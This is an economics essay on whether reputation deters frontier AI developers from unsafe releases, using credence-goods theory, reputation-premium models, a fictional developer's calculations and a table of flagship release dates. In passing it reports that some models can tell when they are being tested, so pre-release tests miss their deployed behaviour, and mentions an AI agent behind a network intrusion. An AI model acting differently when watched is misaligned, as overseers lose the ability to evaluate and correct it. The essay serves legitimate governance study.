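# Reputation as a check on unsafe AI releases when models change constantly

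## What reputation would have to do to deter an unsafe release

A seller's reputation is what outsiders expect of it, given what they know of its past. Economists and lawyers have long treated reputation as a partial substitute for regulation, because a seller who expects cheating to drive away repeat customers has a reason not to cheat. Arbel (2019) criticizes this idea in *Reputation Failure* and finds it in both Adam Smith's lectures and Milton Friedman's claim that the market itself protects consumers.

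Frontier developers are the companies that train and release AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several times a year, they must decide how much testing and what protective measures a new model needs before its release, all of which take money and time. A release is unsafe if the developer saves money or time by giving the model less testing or protection than its risks call for, even if no harm follows. Whether the fear of losing customers, investors and standing deters developers from unsafe releases depends first on what customers, investors and other outsiders can find out.

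### Goods whose quality buyers can and cannot judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can judge before paying from those the buyer can judge only after using the product. Clothes are a standard example of a search good, because the buyer can inspect them in the shop, and wine is a standard example of an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) also lists ordinary goods, such as petrol, whose characteristics buyers already know. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods to Nelson's categories. The buyer often cannot judge the quality of a credence good even after using it.

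Repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in a strange city are the usual examples of credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that if a car needs a small adjustment and the garage replaces the whole engine, the owner gets back a working car and does not notice the difference. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) attributes the problem to the seller knowing better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and to it being cheaper to get the diagnosis and the repair from the same person. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors may differ from their patients in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if surgeons operate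 less freely on people who can check their advice.

An AI model has qualities of all these kinds. Price is a search quality. Speed and everyday usefulness are experience qualities. For example, a programmer who asks for code soon knows whether it runs. The truth of an answer falls between experience and credence, depending on whether the user can check it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) formalizes this. A user who relies on the model for task *x* gets a payoff of 1 − σ²(*x*)/*q*, where σ²(*x*) is the model's average squared error on that task and *q* is high when the stakes are low or checking is easy. Doing without the model yields 0, so relying on it is worthwhile only where σ²(*x*) is smaller than *q*. But users do not observe σ²(*x*). They see benchmark scores and anecdotes about the model in general, not about the question they are asking.

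Resistance to misuse, the thoroughness of testing before release and the chance of a rare, severe failure are almost entirely credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after using a product. An honest customer never tries to misuse the model and never sees the tests, and a period without a severe failure is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a carelessly tested model has a 2% chance of a serious incident each month and a carefully tested one has a 0.2% chance (both figures are invented). A buyer who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then sees six months without an incident, should be only about 53% confident that the model was carefully tested.

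Published test results are of limited help because they can miss a loss of reliability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a study in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm, a change users notice at once. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

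Unlike the mechanic, who knows which repair the car needed, a frontier developer may not know whether its model is safe. Developers know far more than outsiders about their training data and internal test results, but Bengio and colleagues also report that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested. So reputation can at most reward a developer for taking care, and the developer still can't be certain that the care was enough.

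### From harm to deterrence

For reputation to deter an unsafe release, the developer must expect a chain of events to hold:

1. The model causes harm.
2. Outsiders discover that the model was unsafe (detection).
3. They trace the harm to the model and the company that caused it (attribution).
4. Somebody who has something to withhold from the company cares enough to withhold it.
5. The loss that the company expects from all this exceeds what it gains by releasing early.

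Suppose Halden, a fictional frontier developer, has a new model ready for sale. Its testers want six more weeks because they suspect that a persistent user could get the model to break into other people's networks. A rival is about to release something similar, and Halden's managers value going first at $60 million. They put the chance of a serious break-in at 20% if they release now and 8% if they wait and fix what the testers find. Because some risk remains even if they wait, only the difference of 12 percentage points counts against releasing early.

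Suppose Halden releases the model and a criminal uses it to get into a hospital's records. The hospital may notice nothing for months, or may notice an intruder without suspecting that an AI model did the work. Halden's ordinary customers may not notice either, because the model still drafts their letters as well as before. Arbel gives reasons to expect that even when customers do notice a problem, the news will spread poorly. A review or a warning is a public good, because one person does the work of writing it and strangers get the benefit. Information about sellers therefore arrives slowly, over-represents extreme experiences and is partly inauthentic. Arbel cites a comparison that found an average correlation of only 0.18 between online ratings and the scores of the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The bias towards extreme experiences might help publicise a spectacular AI failure, but not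 one that nobody recognises as an AI failure.

Incident databases fill part of the gap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, acknowledges their weaknesses, including selective reporting, missing technical detail and inconsistent accounts of causes. Official reports can also be slow to establish causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the European Commission's approach, in which the first report gives only a likely cause and the final report gives the definitive one.

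Even if the hospital discovers that an AI model was behind the break-in, it still has to find out whose model it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a real 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was the company behind the AI agent responsible, and the connection emerged only when two investigations met. A hospital would presumably find this harder than a technology company did.

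Even when people know which model was involved in a harm, they may dispute who is to blame. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one company supplies training data, a second trains the base model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. Each party's share of the blame is hard to prove, partly because the evidence may be inside closed systems. For reasons like these, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that the company supplying the underlying model suffers no direct loss of reputation.

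That assumption may be too strong, because the public does not need the proof that a court does. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge chains of events in which AI systems contributed to a harm. Participants rated the developer as highly causal even though it was far removed from the harm, and they blamed the human user less when the developer was included in the chain. This suggests that people will readily hold Halden responsible once they know of its part. The study did not test how they would learn of it, since the experimenters laid out the chain for them.

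### Who can punish a developer, and what they can withhold

Consumers can cancel their subscriptions, but a single cancellation costs a developer almost nothing. Deterring an unsafe release would take a great many, and each customer would need a rival that seems better. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Distrust of the whole industry gives customers no reason to leave Halden for a rival. Economists call this a collective reputation, which an industry's members share because outsiders do not tell them apart.

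Business customers can withhold large contracts and employ people who know what to ask, but they may not get answers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that such customers would benefit from developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. When the paper was published in August 2026, frontier developers did not make their safety cases available to customers.

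Investors can withhold capital or demand better terms for it. They seem willing in principle. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners reported by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and agreeing with a statement doesn't commit an investor to act on it, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

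Staff can withhold their labour, and unlike everyone else on the list, they may have seen the tests. An engineer who knows that Halden skipped six weeks of work can resign or tell a journalist. Telling a journalist would provide both detection and attribution, possibly before any harm. Governments can withhold contracts and, where the law allows, permission to sell. A fine is a legal penalty, not a loss of reputation, though a scandal may make officials more willing to impose one. Governments also don't always want more caution. Bengio and colleagues note that governments increasingly see AI development as economically and strategically important, so an official may object to a delay as much as to an accident.

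The hospital is not on this list. It never bought anything from Halden, so it has no business to withdraw. Harm to people who are not the company's customers is third-party harm, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a typical market failure because a company's development costs don't include all the harm its product does to society. Their example is a system that lets people make sexual images of others without consent. The person who makes the images may be a satisfied customer, while the person depicted suffers psychological and social harm. Bengio and colleagues also write that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

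Reputation can repair this failure only if Halden's customers, investors, staff or regulators act, either on the hospital's behalf or out of fear that they will be next. Fear is probably the more dependable motive, but it covers fewer harms. A bank that reads about the hospital may worry about its own records, but it has no such reason to worry about sexual images of strangers.

### What the developer gains by going early

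Finally, the managers compare the gain from releasing early with the expected cost of a scandal. Suppose Halden's managers expect outsiders to discover half of all such break-ins and to trace half of those to Halden. Releasing early then adds only 3 percentage points to the chance of a scandal with the company's name on it, a quarter of the original 12. To outweigh a gain of $60 million, the scandal would have to cost Halden more than $2 billion. If outsiders discovered and traced every break-in, $500 million would be enough. That loss includes the reputation premium, the extra profit that a seller earns over time because buyers trust it. The managers have to estimate all of these figures when they decide, and if they underestimate the chance of discovery, they will release models they would have held back had they estimated it correctly.

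A developer can also gain from releasing a model sooner, even if it is less safe. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, who model firms racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across many tasks. The model's central trade-off is that resources a firm spends on moving faster can't be spent on making its systems safer. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

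Some companies' safety policies let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The reasoning is that one more such model adds little to the existing danger. That may be sound in individual cases, but it would also let Halden tell its critics that a rival went first.

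### Turnover, hidden harm and divided customers

Reputation has kept many sellers honest even though none of the links was perfect. Three features of the AI market make it doubtful how far that experience applies. The first is product turnover, the rate at which a developer replaces one model with the next. By the time an investigator has traced the hospital break-in, Halden may have withdrawn the model, and customers may reasonably ask what the old model tells them about the new one. But both models carry the name Halden, and a company name that covers many products (an umbrella brand) may transfer the blame from one to the other. The second feature is that much of the harm is hidden, either because nobody detects it or because nobody can tell whose model caused it.

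Customers may also be segmented by politics, with different groups judging the same conduct differently. If Halden delays its model, one group may see prudence while another sees an excuse for controlling what people can do with AI. Some of the customers Halden loses over a lapse may be ones it would have lost anyway, and others may come to it because they dislike its critics.

No single kind of evidence covers all the links. Formal models of reputation can show which conditions would be enough for deterrence and which would destroy it, but not whether AI companies meet them. Laboratory experiments can isolate causes, for example by showing a seller's record to one group of buyers and hiding it from another, but they use small sums and an artificial product. Field studies of garages, restaurants and auditors observe real sellers with livelihoods at stake, but failures in those trades are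 mostly smaller and more frequent than the ones that matter most here. Event studies estimate what an accident or scandal costs a company from how far its share price moves beyond what the overall market would predict. They require a traded share and a public event, so they miss harms that nobody discovered.

The most direct evidence comes from records of what AI customers and developers did after safety failures, but there are few of these. A new model or a price cut also often arrives in the same weeks as the scandal, which makes it hard to tell why customers stayed or left. Audits, public ratings, insurance and liability are relevant to a different question, whether someone outside can strengthen the weak links. For example, if a tester found the hole in Halden's model before the criminal did, the first three links would be unnecessary.

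## How the profit from being trusted can pay for quality

Customers who leave after a scandal punish a developer only if it was making money from them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, give the standard account of why this matters. They assume that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about money. Buyers know which firm made each product and tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses them all. Klein and Leffler show that even such well-informed buyers can't keep sellers honest if competition has pushed the price down to cost.

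### Why a trusted seller must earn more than its costs

Suppose a product costs $10 to make carefully and $6 to make carelessly. Buyers can't tell the two versions apart until they have used them, and money earns 5% interest between one purchase and the next. If the careful version sells for $10, an honest seller makes no profit, now or later. A seller that secretly switches to the careless version makes $4 on each unit and then loses its customers, but it was making no profit from them anyway, so it cheats. Buyers who expect this will pay no more than $6, so nobody makes the careful version, even if many people would gladly pay $10 for it.

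At a price of $10.20, an honest seller earns 20 cents a unit for as long as buyers trust it. An endless stream of 20 cents is worth $4 at 5% interest, which equals what the seller would gain by cheating, so at any higher price the seller earns more by staying honest. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" and find the idea in Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because people entrusted them with precious metals.

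*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) explains why newcomers might not compete the premium away. A newcomer has no reputation, so buyers at first pay it only the $6 that a careless product is worth. If it makes the careful version, it loses $4 a unit at first and then earns 20 cents a period, an ordinary 5% return on what it spent to become trusted. In Klein and Leffler's version, newcomers spend the money on things that are useless to anyone else, such as a logo or an advertising campaign. That spending works like collateral, because the firm loses the value of what it bought if buyers stop trusting it.

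The premium has to be larger if cheating is hard to detect. An earlier version of Shapiro's article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives safety features as an example of something buyers may be unable to judge even after purchase. If buyers notice the careless version only one time in fifty, the premium must be fifty times as large, $10 instead of 20 cents. The careful version then has to sell for $20, and many buyers would sensibly settle for the careless one at $6.

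Klerman (2018), in *Reputational Economies of Scale*, argues that defects are easier to detect when the seller is large. If each sale has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a defect, 10,000 sales have about a 1% chance of exposing it, and a million sales about 63%. Frontier developers should benefit from this because their models answer an enormous number of requests. But the calculation assumes that each sale has an independent chance of exposing the defect, and a weakness that only a skilled attacker can find may stay hidden however many ordinary requests the model answers.

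### How competition can erode the premium

Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, doubts that the premium survives when sellers compete for market share. A seller deciding whether to cheat weighs today's saving against the profit on future sales, and today's price affects neither. The seller can therefore cut its price for one period and still have the same incentive to deliver quality, provided that it expects to earn the premium later. If the new customers stay, the price cut is profitable. But rivals can do the same, and the premium that gave buyers reason to trust every seller's quality may disappear. Shapiro rules this out by assuming that buyers distrust a newcomer who charges too little, but Kranton points out that Shapiro admits this belief is not fully rational.

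Some competition may still help. *Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) analyses a market where one firm can cheat and its rivals cannot. With a few rivals, a firm that loses its reputation loses customers and has to lower its price, so it is punished more harshly than a monopolist would be. But if there are very many rivals, the firm earns almost nothing even when it is trusted, so it cheats.

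The frontier AI market has few sellers, which might put it in the useful middle range of competition. But Bar-Isaac finds that making rivals' products more alike has similar effects to adding rivals, so a few developers with nearly interchangeable models could erode the premium about as much as many developers could. Developers can also buy market share by offering cheap or free access to a new model, much like the temporary price cut Kranton describes.

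### When skimping once does not pay

The same reasoning gives a condition for a single unsafe release. Let *s* be what the developer saves by skimping, including the value of releasing sooner. Let *m* be its margin per release cycle, meaning its revenue minus the costs it would avoid if it lost those sales. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar of profit one cycle from now. If the developer keeps its customers, its future margins are worth

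δ*m* + δ²*m* + δ³*m* + … = δ*m*/(1 − δ).

Now let *q* be the chance of detection, counting only cases in which outsiders also trace the fault to the company, and let ℓ be the share of future margin that it then loses for good. Skimping does not pay if

*s* ≤ *q* × ℓ × δ*m*/(1 − δ).

Klerman's formula gives the same threshold for a seller that loses everything when caught (ℓ = 1), even though the formula describes a seller that cheats every time until someone notices. If a careful developer could also have an accident, *q* should include only the amount by which skimping raises the chance of a scandal.

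Suppose Halden, the fictional developer whose testers wanted six more weeks, earns a margin of $1 billion per release cycle and has a discount factor of 0.97, which amounts to just under 10% interest a year if it releases three models a year. Its future margins are then worth about $32 billion. If outsiders have a 50% chance of catching it skimping and it would lose 20% of its margin if caught, reputation deters any skimping that saves less than about $3.2 billion. That is probably more than any round of testing would cost. With a 2% chance of detection and a 5% loss, reputation deters only skimping that saves less than about $32 million, which is below the $60 million that Halden's managers thought going first was worth. Halden's profits are the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the chance of detection and the size of the loss that follows.

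In the earlier example, a scandal had to cost Halden more than $2 billion to outweigh that $60 million. Two billion dollars is about 6% of Halden's future margin, so the requirement seems fairly modest.

Being large may also give an AI developer more reason to protect its reputation. A manufacturer that cheats on quality usually saves on every unit, so a larger one has more to gain as well as more to lose. But much of the cost of testing an AI model is the same however many customers use it, so as a developer grows, the saving from skipping tests grows more slowly than the profit it puts at risk. The value of releasing first, however, probably does grow with the number of customers.

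In their survey *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) name four factors that determine how well reputation works. Three correspond roughly to terms in the condition: how fast buyers learn (*q*), how much the seller values the future (δ), and how sensitive demand is to reputation (ℓ). The fourth, how uncertain buyers are about the seller, has no counterpart because the condition treats every developer as willing to cheat if the profit is large enough. Real customers may also be trying to learn whether a company is competent or careful by nature, and they could leave because a failure changed their minds about that.

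### A lead that may not last

The calculations so far assume that Halden keeps its position forever unless a scandal damages it. Suppose instead that it has a 20% chance in every cycle of losing the market lead for reasons unrelated to safety, and that it earns no margin afterwards. A dollar of next cycle's margin is then worth 0.8 × 0.97, or 77.6 cents, and Halden's future margins are worth about $3.5 billion instead of $32 billion. The largest saving that reputation can deter Halden from pursuing falls roughly ninefold, from $3.2 billion to about $350 million in one case and from $32 million to about $3.5 million in the other. In the six-week example, the scandal would now have to cost Halden about 58% of its future margin, instead of 6%, to be a deterrent.

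A developer that falls behind usually keeps some of its margin, so the ninefold fall is an extreme case. If Halden kept half its margin after losing the lead, its future margins would be worth about $18 billion, and deterrence would fall by a little under half. How much an insecure lead weakens reputation as a check therefore depends heavily on how much the second-placed company earns.

The risk of losing the lead can also make delay more expensive. If waiting six weeks raised that risk from 20% to 25% for one cycle, and a lost lead again meant no margin, the delay would cost Halden about $217 million in expected profit, far more than the $60 million its managers estimated. So a developer in a close race may have less to lose from a scandal and more to gain from the release that causes it. The risk of a company losing its place in the market is separate from the problem of its product being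 replaced.

### The most a company can lose

A company cannot lose more than all of its future margin in a scandal, so ℓ cannot exceed 1. With a secure lead, Halden can lose at most about $32 billion. If one of its models caused $500 billion of damage, its owners would lose no more than they would if an accident caused $50 billion of damage and destroyed the company.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the same limit in liability law. A person with $30,000 treats a court judgment of $100,000 as if it were for $30,000, since that is all the court can collect. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Shavell finds that when people must pay for any accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and above a certain level of assets, people take more care the more they own.

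Shavell writes about damages, but the argument also applies to lost business because the same company bears both penalties. For that reason, the penalties don't simply add up, since a developer that a court has already bankrupted has no reputation premium left to lose.

The gap is widest for the worst accidents. If extra testing would cut the chance of a $500 billion accident by one percentage point, it is worth $5 billion to society but at most about $320 million to Halden, even if detection is certain and every customer would leave. Halden would therefore refuse to spend $400 million on it. Managers who dread causing a disaster might spend the money anyway, but they would be acting from conscience, which Klein and Leffler deliberately leave out of their analysis.

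### Whether AI developers meet the assumptions

In these theories, buyers all abandon a seller who cheats without having to organise a boycott, because each expects to get the careless version next time and leaves out of self-interest. The punishment is therefore only as reliable as buyers' fear that the defect will affect them. When the harm falls on third parties, as in the hospital break-in, a customer who gives up a model that still works well for them acts against their own interest.

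Even where buyers bear the harm, the punishment depends on what they expect. Bar-Isaac notes that another outcome is always possible, in which buyers expect poor quality and the firm supplies it because it has no trust to protect. The theory therefore shows only that reputation can sustain quality. Klerman also concedes that this kind of theory requires buyers to know a great deal, including the seller's costs and the chance of detection, and to hear about every failure.

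The deterrent also depends on buyers staying away after a scandal. If Halden lost 20% of its margin to a scandal but regained it after four release cycles, reputation would deter only corner-cutting that saved up to about $370 million, instead of $3.2 billion. Forgiveness may be reasonable, since careful developers have accidents too, but here it removes almost nine-tenths of the deterrent.

Klein and Leffler also show that no premium is large enough to prevent cheating if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale. The firm will cheat in the last period because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for quality then, so the firm has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The premium can still work if buyers know only that the firm will close some day. AI developers have no announced closing date,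 so this is probably not a serious worry for them. A developer that believes one release will decide the race is more worrying. If it expects no rivals after winning and no margin after losing, it will hardly care what customers think of it later.

Finally, there has to be a premium, and some frontier developers lose money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In the theory's terms, I think an operating loss is the wrong measure of whether a company has a premium to lose.

 

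A firm is deterred by the margin it would lose on the sales that a scandal drove away, and that margin depends on which costs it could shed along with those sales. Klein and Leffler distinguish costs that a firm can recover, such as the cost of a machine rented for one period, from long-term commitments it cannot escape. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, which it could presumably let lapse if customers left. But Rijo also reports $895.4 billion of computing commitments. To the extent that Anthropic could not transfer these to other firms, it would still owe the money after losing the sales, so a scandal would cost it far more than its current profits suggest. If rivals were eager to take over the capacity, the commitments would deter much less.

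Klein and Leffler observe that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium today, because more of the profit it could lose is still to come. If Halden's margin grew by 1% per cycle, its future margins would be worth about $48 billion instead of $32 billion. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times what it was a year earlier. But Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that growth was slowing.

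Even Anthropic's net losses, which are far larger than its operating losses, suggest that investors expected large profits later. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment tied to its soaring valuation. A company can lose expected profits as well as current ones.

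None of these figures separates what customers pay for trust from what they pay for capability. MarketWatch reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay based on usage. Many of them could presumably cut back quickly. But if they chose Claude because it writes the best code, and would stay after a safety scandal for the same reason, the profit from their business gives Anthropic no incentive to avoid a scandal.

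## Models of reputation when the product keeps being replaced

The calculations for Halden assumed that customers would take business away from the company if they learned it had skimped on safety in a release, even if it had since replaced the model. In theory, constant replacement doesn't have to weaken reputation, but it does if a developer must pay for safety again with every model, or if customers judge each model separately instead of judging the company.

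### How quickly flagships replace one another

The table lists the flagship models of three developers in 2025 and 2026. A flagship is the most capable general-purpose model that a company offered widely at the time. A second date shows when the company stopped, or plans to stop, serving the model through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Most of the release dates for OpenAI and Anthropic come from endoflife.date, a volunteer-run tracker. The other dates come mainly from OpenAI and Google notices, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and, for Google's latest changes, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

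| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5: 27 Feb 2025 – 14 Jul 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 24 Feb 2025 – 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Pro: 5 Feb 2025 – 9 Dec 2025 |
| o3: 16 Apr 2025 – 11 Dec 2026 | Claude Opus 4: 22 May 2025 – 15 Jun 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 25 Mar 2025 – 1 Dec 2026 |
| GPT-5: 7 Aug 2025 – 11 Dec 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1: 5 Aug 2025 – 5 Aug 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro: 18 Nov 2025 – 9 Mar 2026 |
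| GPT-5.1: 12 Nov 2025 – 1 Apr 2027 | Claude Opus 4.5: 24 Nov 2025 – 22 Jan 2027 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 19 Feb 2026 |
| GPT-5.2: 11 Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6: 5 Feb 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon: 13 Oct 2026 – 15 Dec 2026 |
| GPT-5.4: 5 Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7: 16 Apr 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 10 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-5.5: 23 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8: 28 May 2026 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: 9 Jul 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 9 Jun 2026 | |
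| GPT-6 Astra: 3 Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1: 1 Sep 2026 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: 17 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 9 Nov 2026 | |

The median gap between flagship releases was 75 days at OpenAI and 73 days at Anthropic, or about five flagships a year at each company. Google's median was 93 days, but its gaps ranged from 28 to 238 days. It also released four Flash models during the 236 days between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. A looser definition of a flagship would shorten all these gaps.

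A model usually stays on sale for a while after losing the top spot. Anthropic says it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, and its four flagships with an end date in the table last 12 to 14 months. At OpenAI, how long a model stays available depends on the customer. GPT-5.1 left the ChatGPT app after four months, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but businesses can use it through the API until April 2027. Gemini 4 Argon is an exception and will last only nine weeks.

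### Why reputations fade and what renews them

In the theory of the reputation premium, buyers abandon a seller they catch cheating. Other economists treat reputation as buyers' estimate of the probability that a seller is good, which they revise as noisy evidence arrives. Suppose a bad report is twice as likely to come out about a careless developer as about a careful one. After one bad report, a customer who thought there was a 50% chance that Halden was careful will lower that estimate to 33%, but a customer who started at 99% will lower it only to 98%. A company with an excellent name can therefore skimp and lose little trust.

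*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2010) describes two earlier theories in which the market's slow learning undermines effort. In Mailath and Samuelson's 2001 theory, a competent firm works hard to distinguish itself from an incompetent one, but stops once its reputation is so high that new evidence barely changes it. A firm just below that level then has less reason to improve its reputation, and effort collapses at each lower level in turn. In Holmström's 1999 theory, a seller works to make the market overrate its ability. If that ability never changes, the market gradually learns it, and extra effort no longer improves the seller's reputation.

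*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that if buyers see only imperfect evidence of what a seller does, the seller cannot forever keep a reputation for conduct that would not be credible if buyers knew what kind of seller it was. If Halden tests only when testing is profitable, it might pass for a company that tests on principle for a while, but not indefinitely.

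These results depend on the seller's underlying characteristics staying the same. Buyers can't finish learning about a seller that keeps changing, so its actions continue to affect their opinion. *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) models a market in which there is always a small chance that a different firm has replaced a seller without consumers noticing.

A new AI model can renew doubt in much the same way. Suppose the customer who was 99% sure of Halden thinks there is a 20% chance that it changed its practices for the new model, and that changed practices are as likely to be careless as careful. Their confidence in the new model starts at 89%, and one bad report lowers it to about 80%. Before the release, the same report would have lowered their confidence by one percentage point instead of almost nine. One effect of turnover is therefore to strengthen reputation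 as a check, because a trusted developer can't rely on its good name alone.

### When investing in quality pays

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's theory, published in 2013, is about a firm whose quality lasts for a while and then becomes obsolete. The firm's product is either high quality, worth 1 a year to buyers, or low quality, worth 0. Buyers see neither the quality nor the firm's investment in it, so they pay a price equal to the probability they give to high quality. This probability, *x*, is the firm's reputation.

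Quality stays the same until a shock arrives, and there are λ shocks a year on average. Each shock replaces the old quality with a new one, which is high if the firm is investing at that moment and low otherwise. Investing costs *c* a year. For an AI developer, a shock is most naturally read as the release of a new model, so λ is 3 for Halden and about 5 for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Let Δ be the value of quality, meaning how much more a firm is worth with a high-quality product than with a low-quality one when its reputation is the same. Investment matters only when a shock arrives, so investing pays when

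λΔ > *c*.

A firm earns nothing extra on the day it achieves high quality, because buyers can't see the quality and the price doesn't move. It earns more later, because high quality makes good news more likely or bad news less likely. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call the resulting stream of gains "reputational dividends". The stream stops when the next shock arrives, so they discount it at *r* + λ, where *r* is the interest rate and λ is the arrival rate of shocks.

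In their theory the dividend varies with the firm's reputation. If it were a constant *D* a year, Δ would equal *D*/(*r* + λ), which is what one careful release would be worth to the developer. A year of careful releases would be worth λ*D*/(*r* + λ). The figures below assume a dividend of $100 million a year and 10% interest.

| Releases a year | Gain per careful release | Gain per year of careful releases |
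|---|---|---|
| 1 | $91 million | $91 million |
| 3 | $32 million | $97 million |
| 5 | $20 million | $98 million |

Suppose proper testing costs $25 million per model. A developer that releases three models a year gains from paying for it, but one that releases five does not. A permanent team that gave every model the same protection for $75 million a year would be worth paying for at either rate. Faster turnover therefore weakens the incentive for work that developers must repeat with every release, but slightly strengthens it for work that carries over to later models.

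AI companies have to test each new model for safety, because it may fail in ways its predecessor did not, but their secure computers, systems for spotting misuse and experienced staff carry over from one model to the next. As releases speed up, a developer that cares only about its reputation would therefore shift its spending towards these lasting protections and skimp most on testing the model it is about to release.

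### Good news, bad news and very fast turnover

The kind of news that reaches buyers matters as much as how often the product changes. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn first suppose that buyers learn only from breakthroughs, events that prove the quality is high. A firm with a poor reputation then invests because it has the most to gain, while a firm that has just had a breakthrough stops investing until its reputation has slipped. If buyers instead learn only from breakdowns, events that prove the quality is low, a respected firm keeps investing because one breakdown would destroy its reputation, while a firm that has already lost its reputation stops. A related paper, *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013), finds that a firm also stops investing when its reputation is so low that it is close to leaving the market.

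News about AI safety is mostly bad news, since nobody reports the break-in that a careful developer prevented. Bad news should restrain the most respected developers best when it proves carelessness, but few AI incidents do, because careful developers have accidents too. When the evidence is inconclusive and investment costs little, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that firms with low and middling reputations invest while those near the top do not. Documents showing that managers overruled their testers would be much closer to proof of carelessness than an accident would, so leaks may do more than incidents to keep a respected developer careful.

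Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also show that if λ, the rate of turnover, is high enough, there can be an equilibrium in which firms never take care, whatever kind of news buyers receive. Buyers expect every new product to be poor, and a good one becomes obsolete before they can learn that it is good, so a firm has no reason to make one. If buyers learn only from breakthroughs, this is the only equilibrium at these rates.

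Conclusive bad news is the exception. Investment can then survive any speed of turnover if

λ/(*r* + λ + μ) × μ(1 − *c*)/*r* > *c*,

where μ is the number of breakdowns a year that a low-quality product would suffer. At 10% interest and three releases a year, a firm may be willing to invest up to 88% of what quality is worth to buyers if a poor product would break down once a year. If it would break down once a century, the limit is about 9%. Going from three releases a year to five raises the first limit by only about one percentage point and the second by about a tenth of a point. So where bad news is conclusive, the rarity of severe failures is a much bigger obstacle than the pace of releases.

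This exception requires buyers so unforgiving that after one breakdown they expect only poor products from the firm, which then has no reason to make better ones. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show that extra good news can reduce investment, because it gives a disgraced firm a second chance. An AI developer would get a similar second chance if customers took an impressive new model as a sign that the company had become more careful.

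The reputation models do not specify how many releases a year count as very fast, but that threshold must depend on how quickly buyers learn. Programmers find out within days whether a new AI model writes good code, so five releases a year is slow for them, but it is fast for judging safety if serious faults take a year to surface. Reputation could therefore hold developers to their claims about usefulness while doing little for safety.

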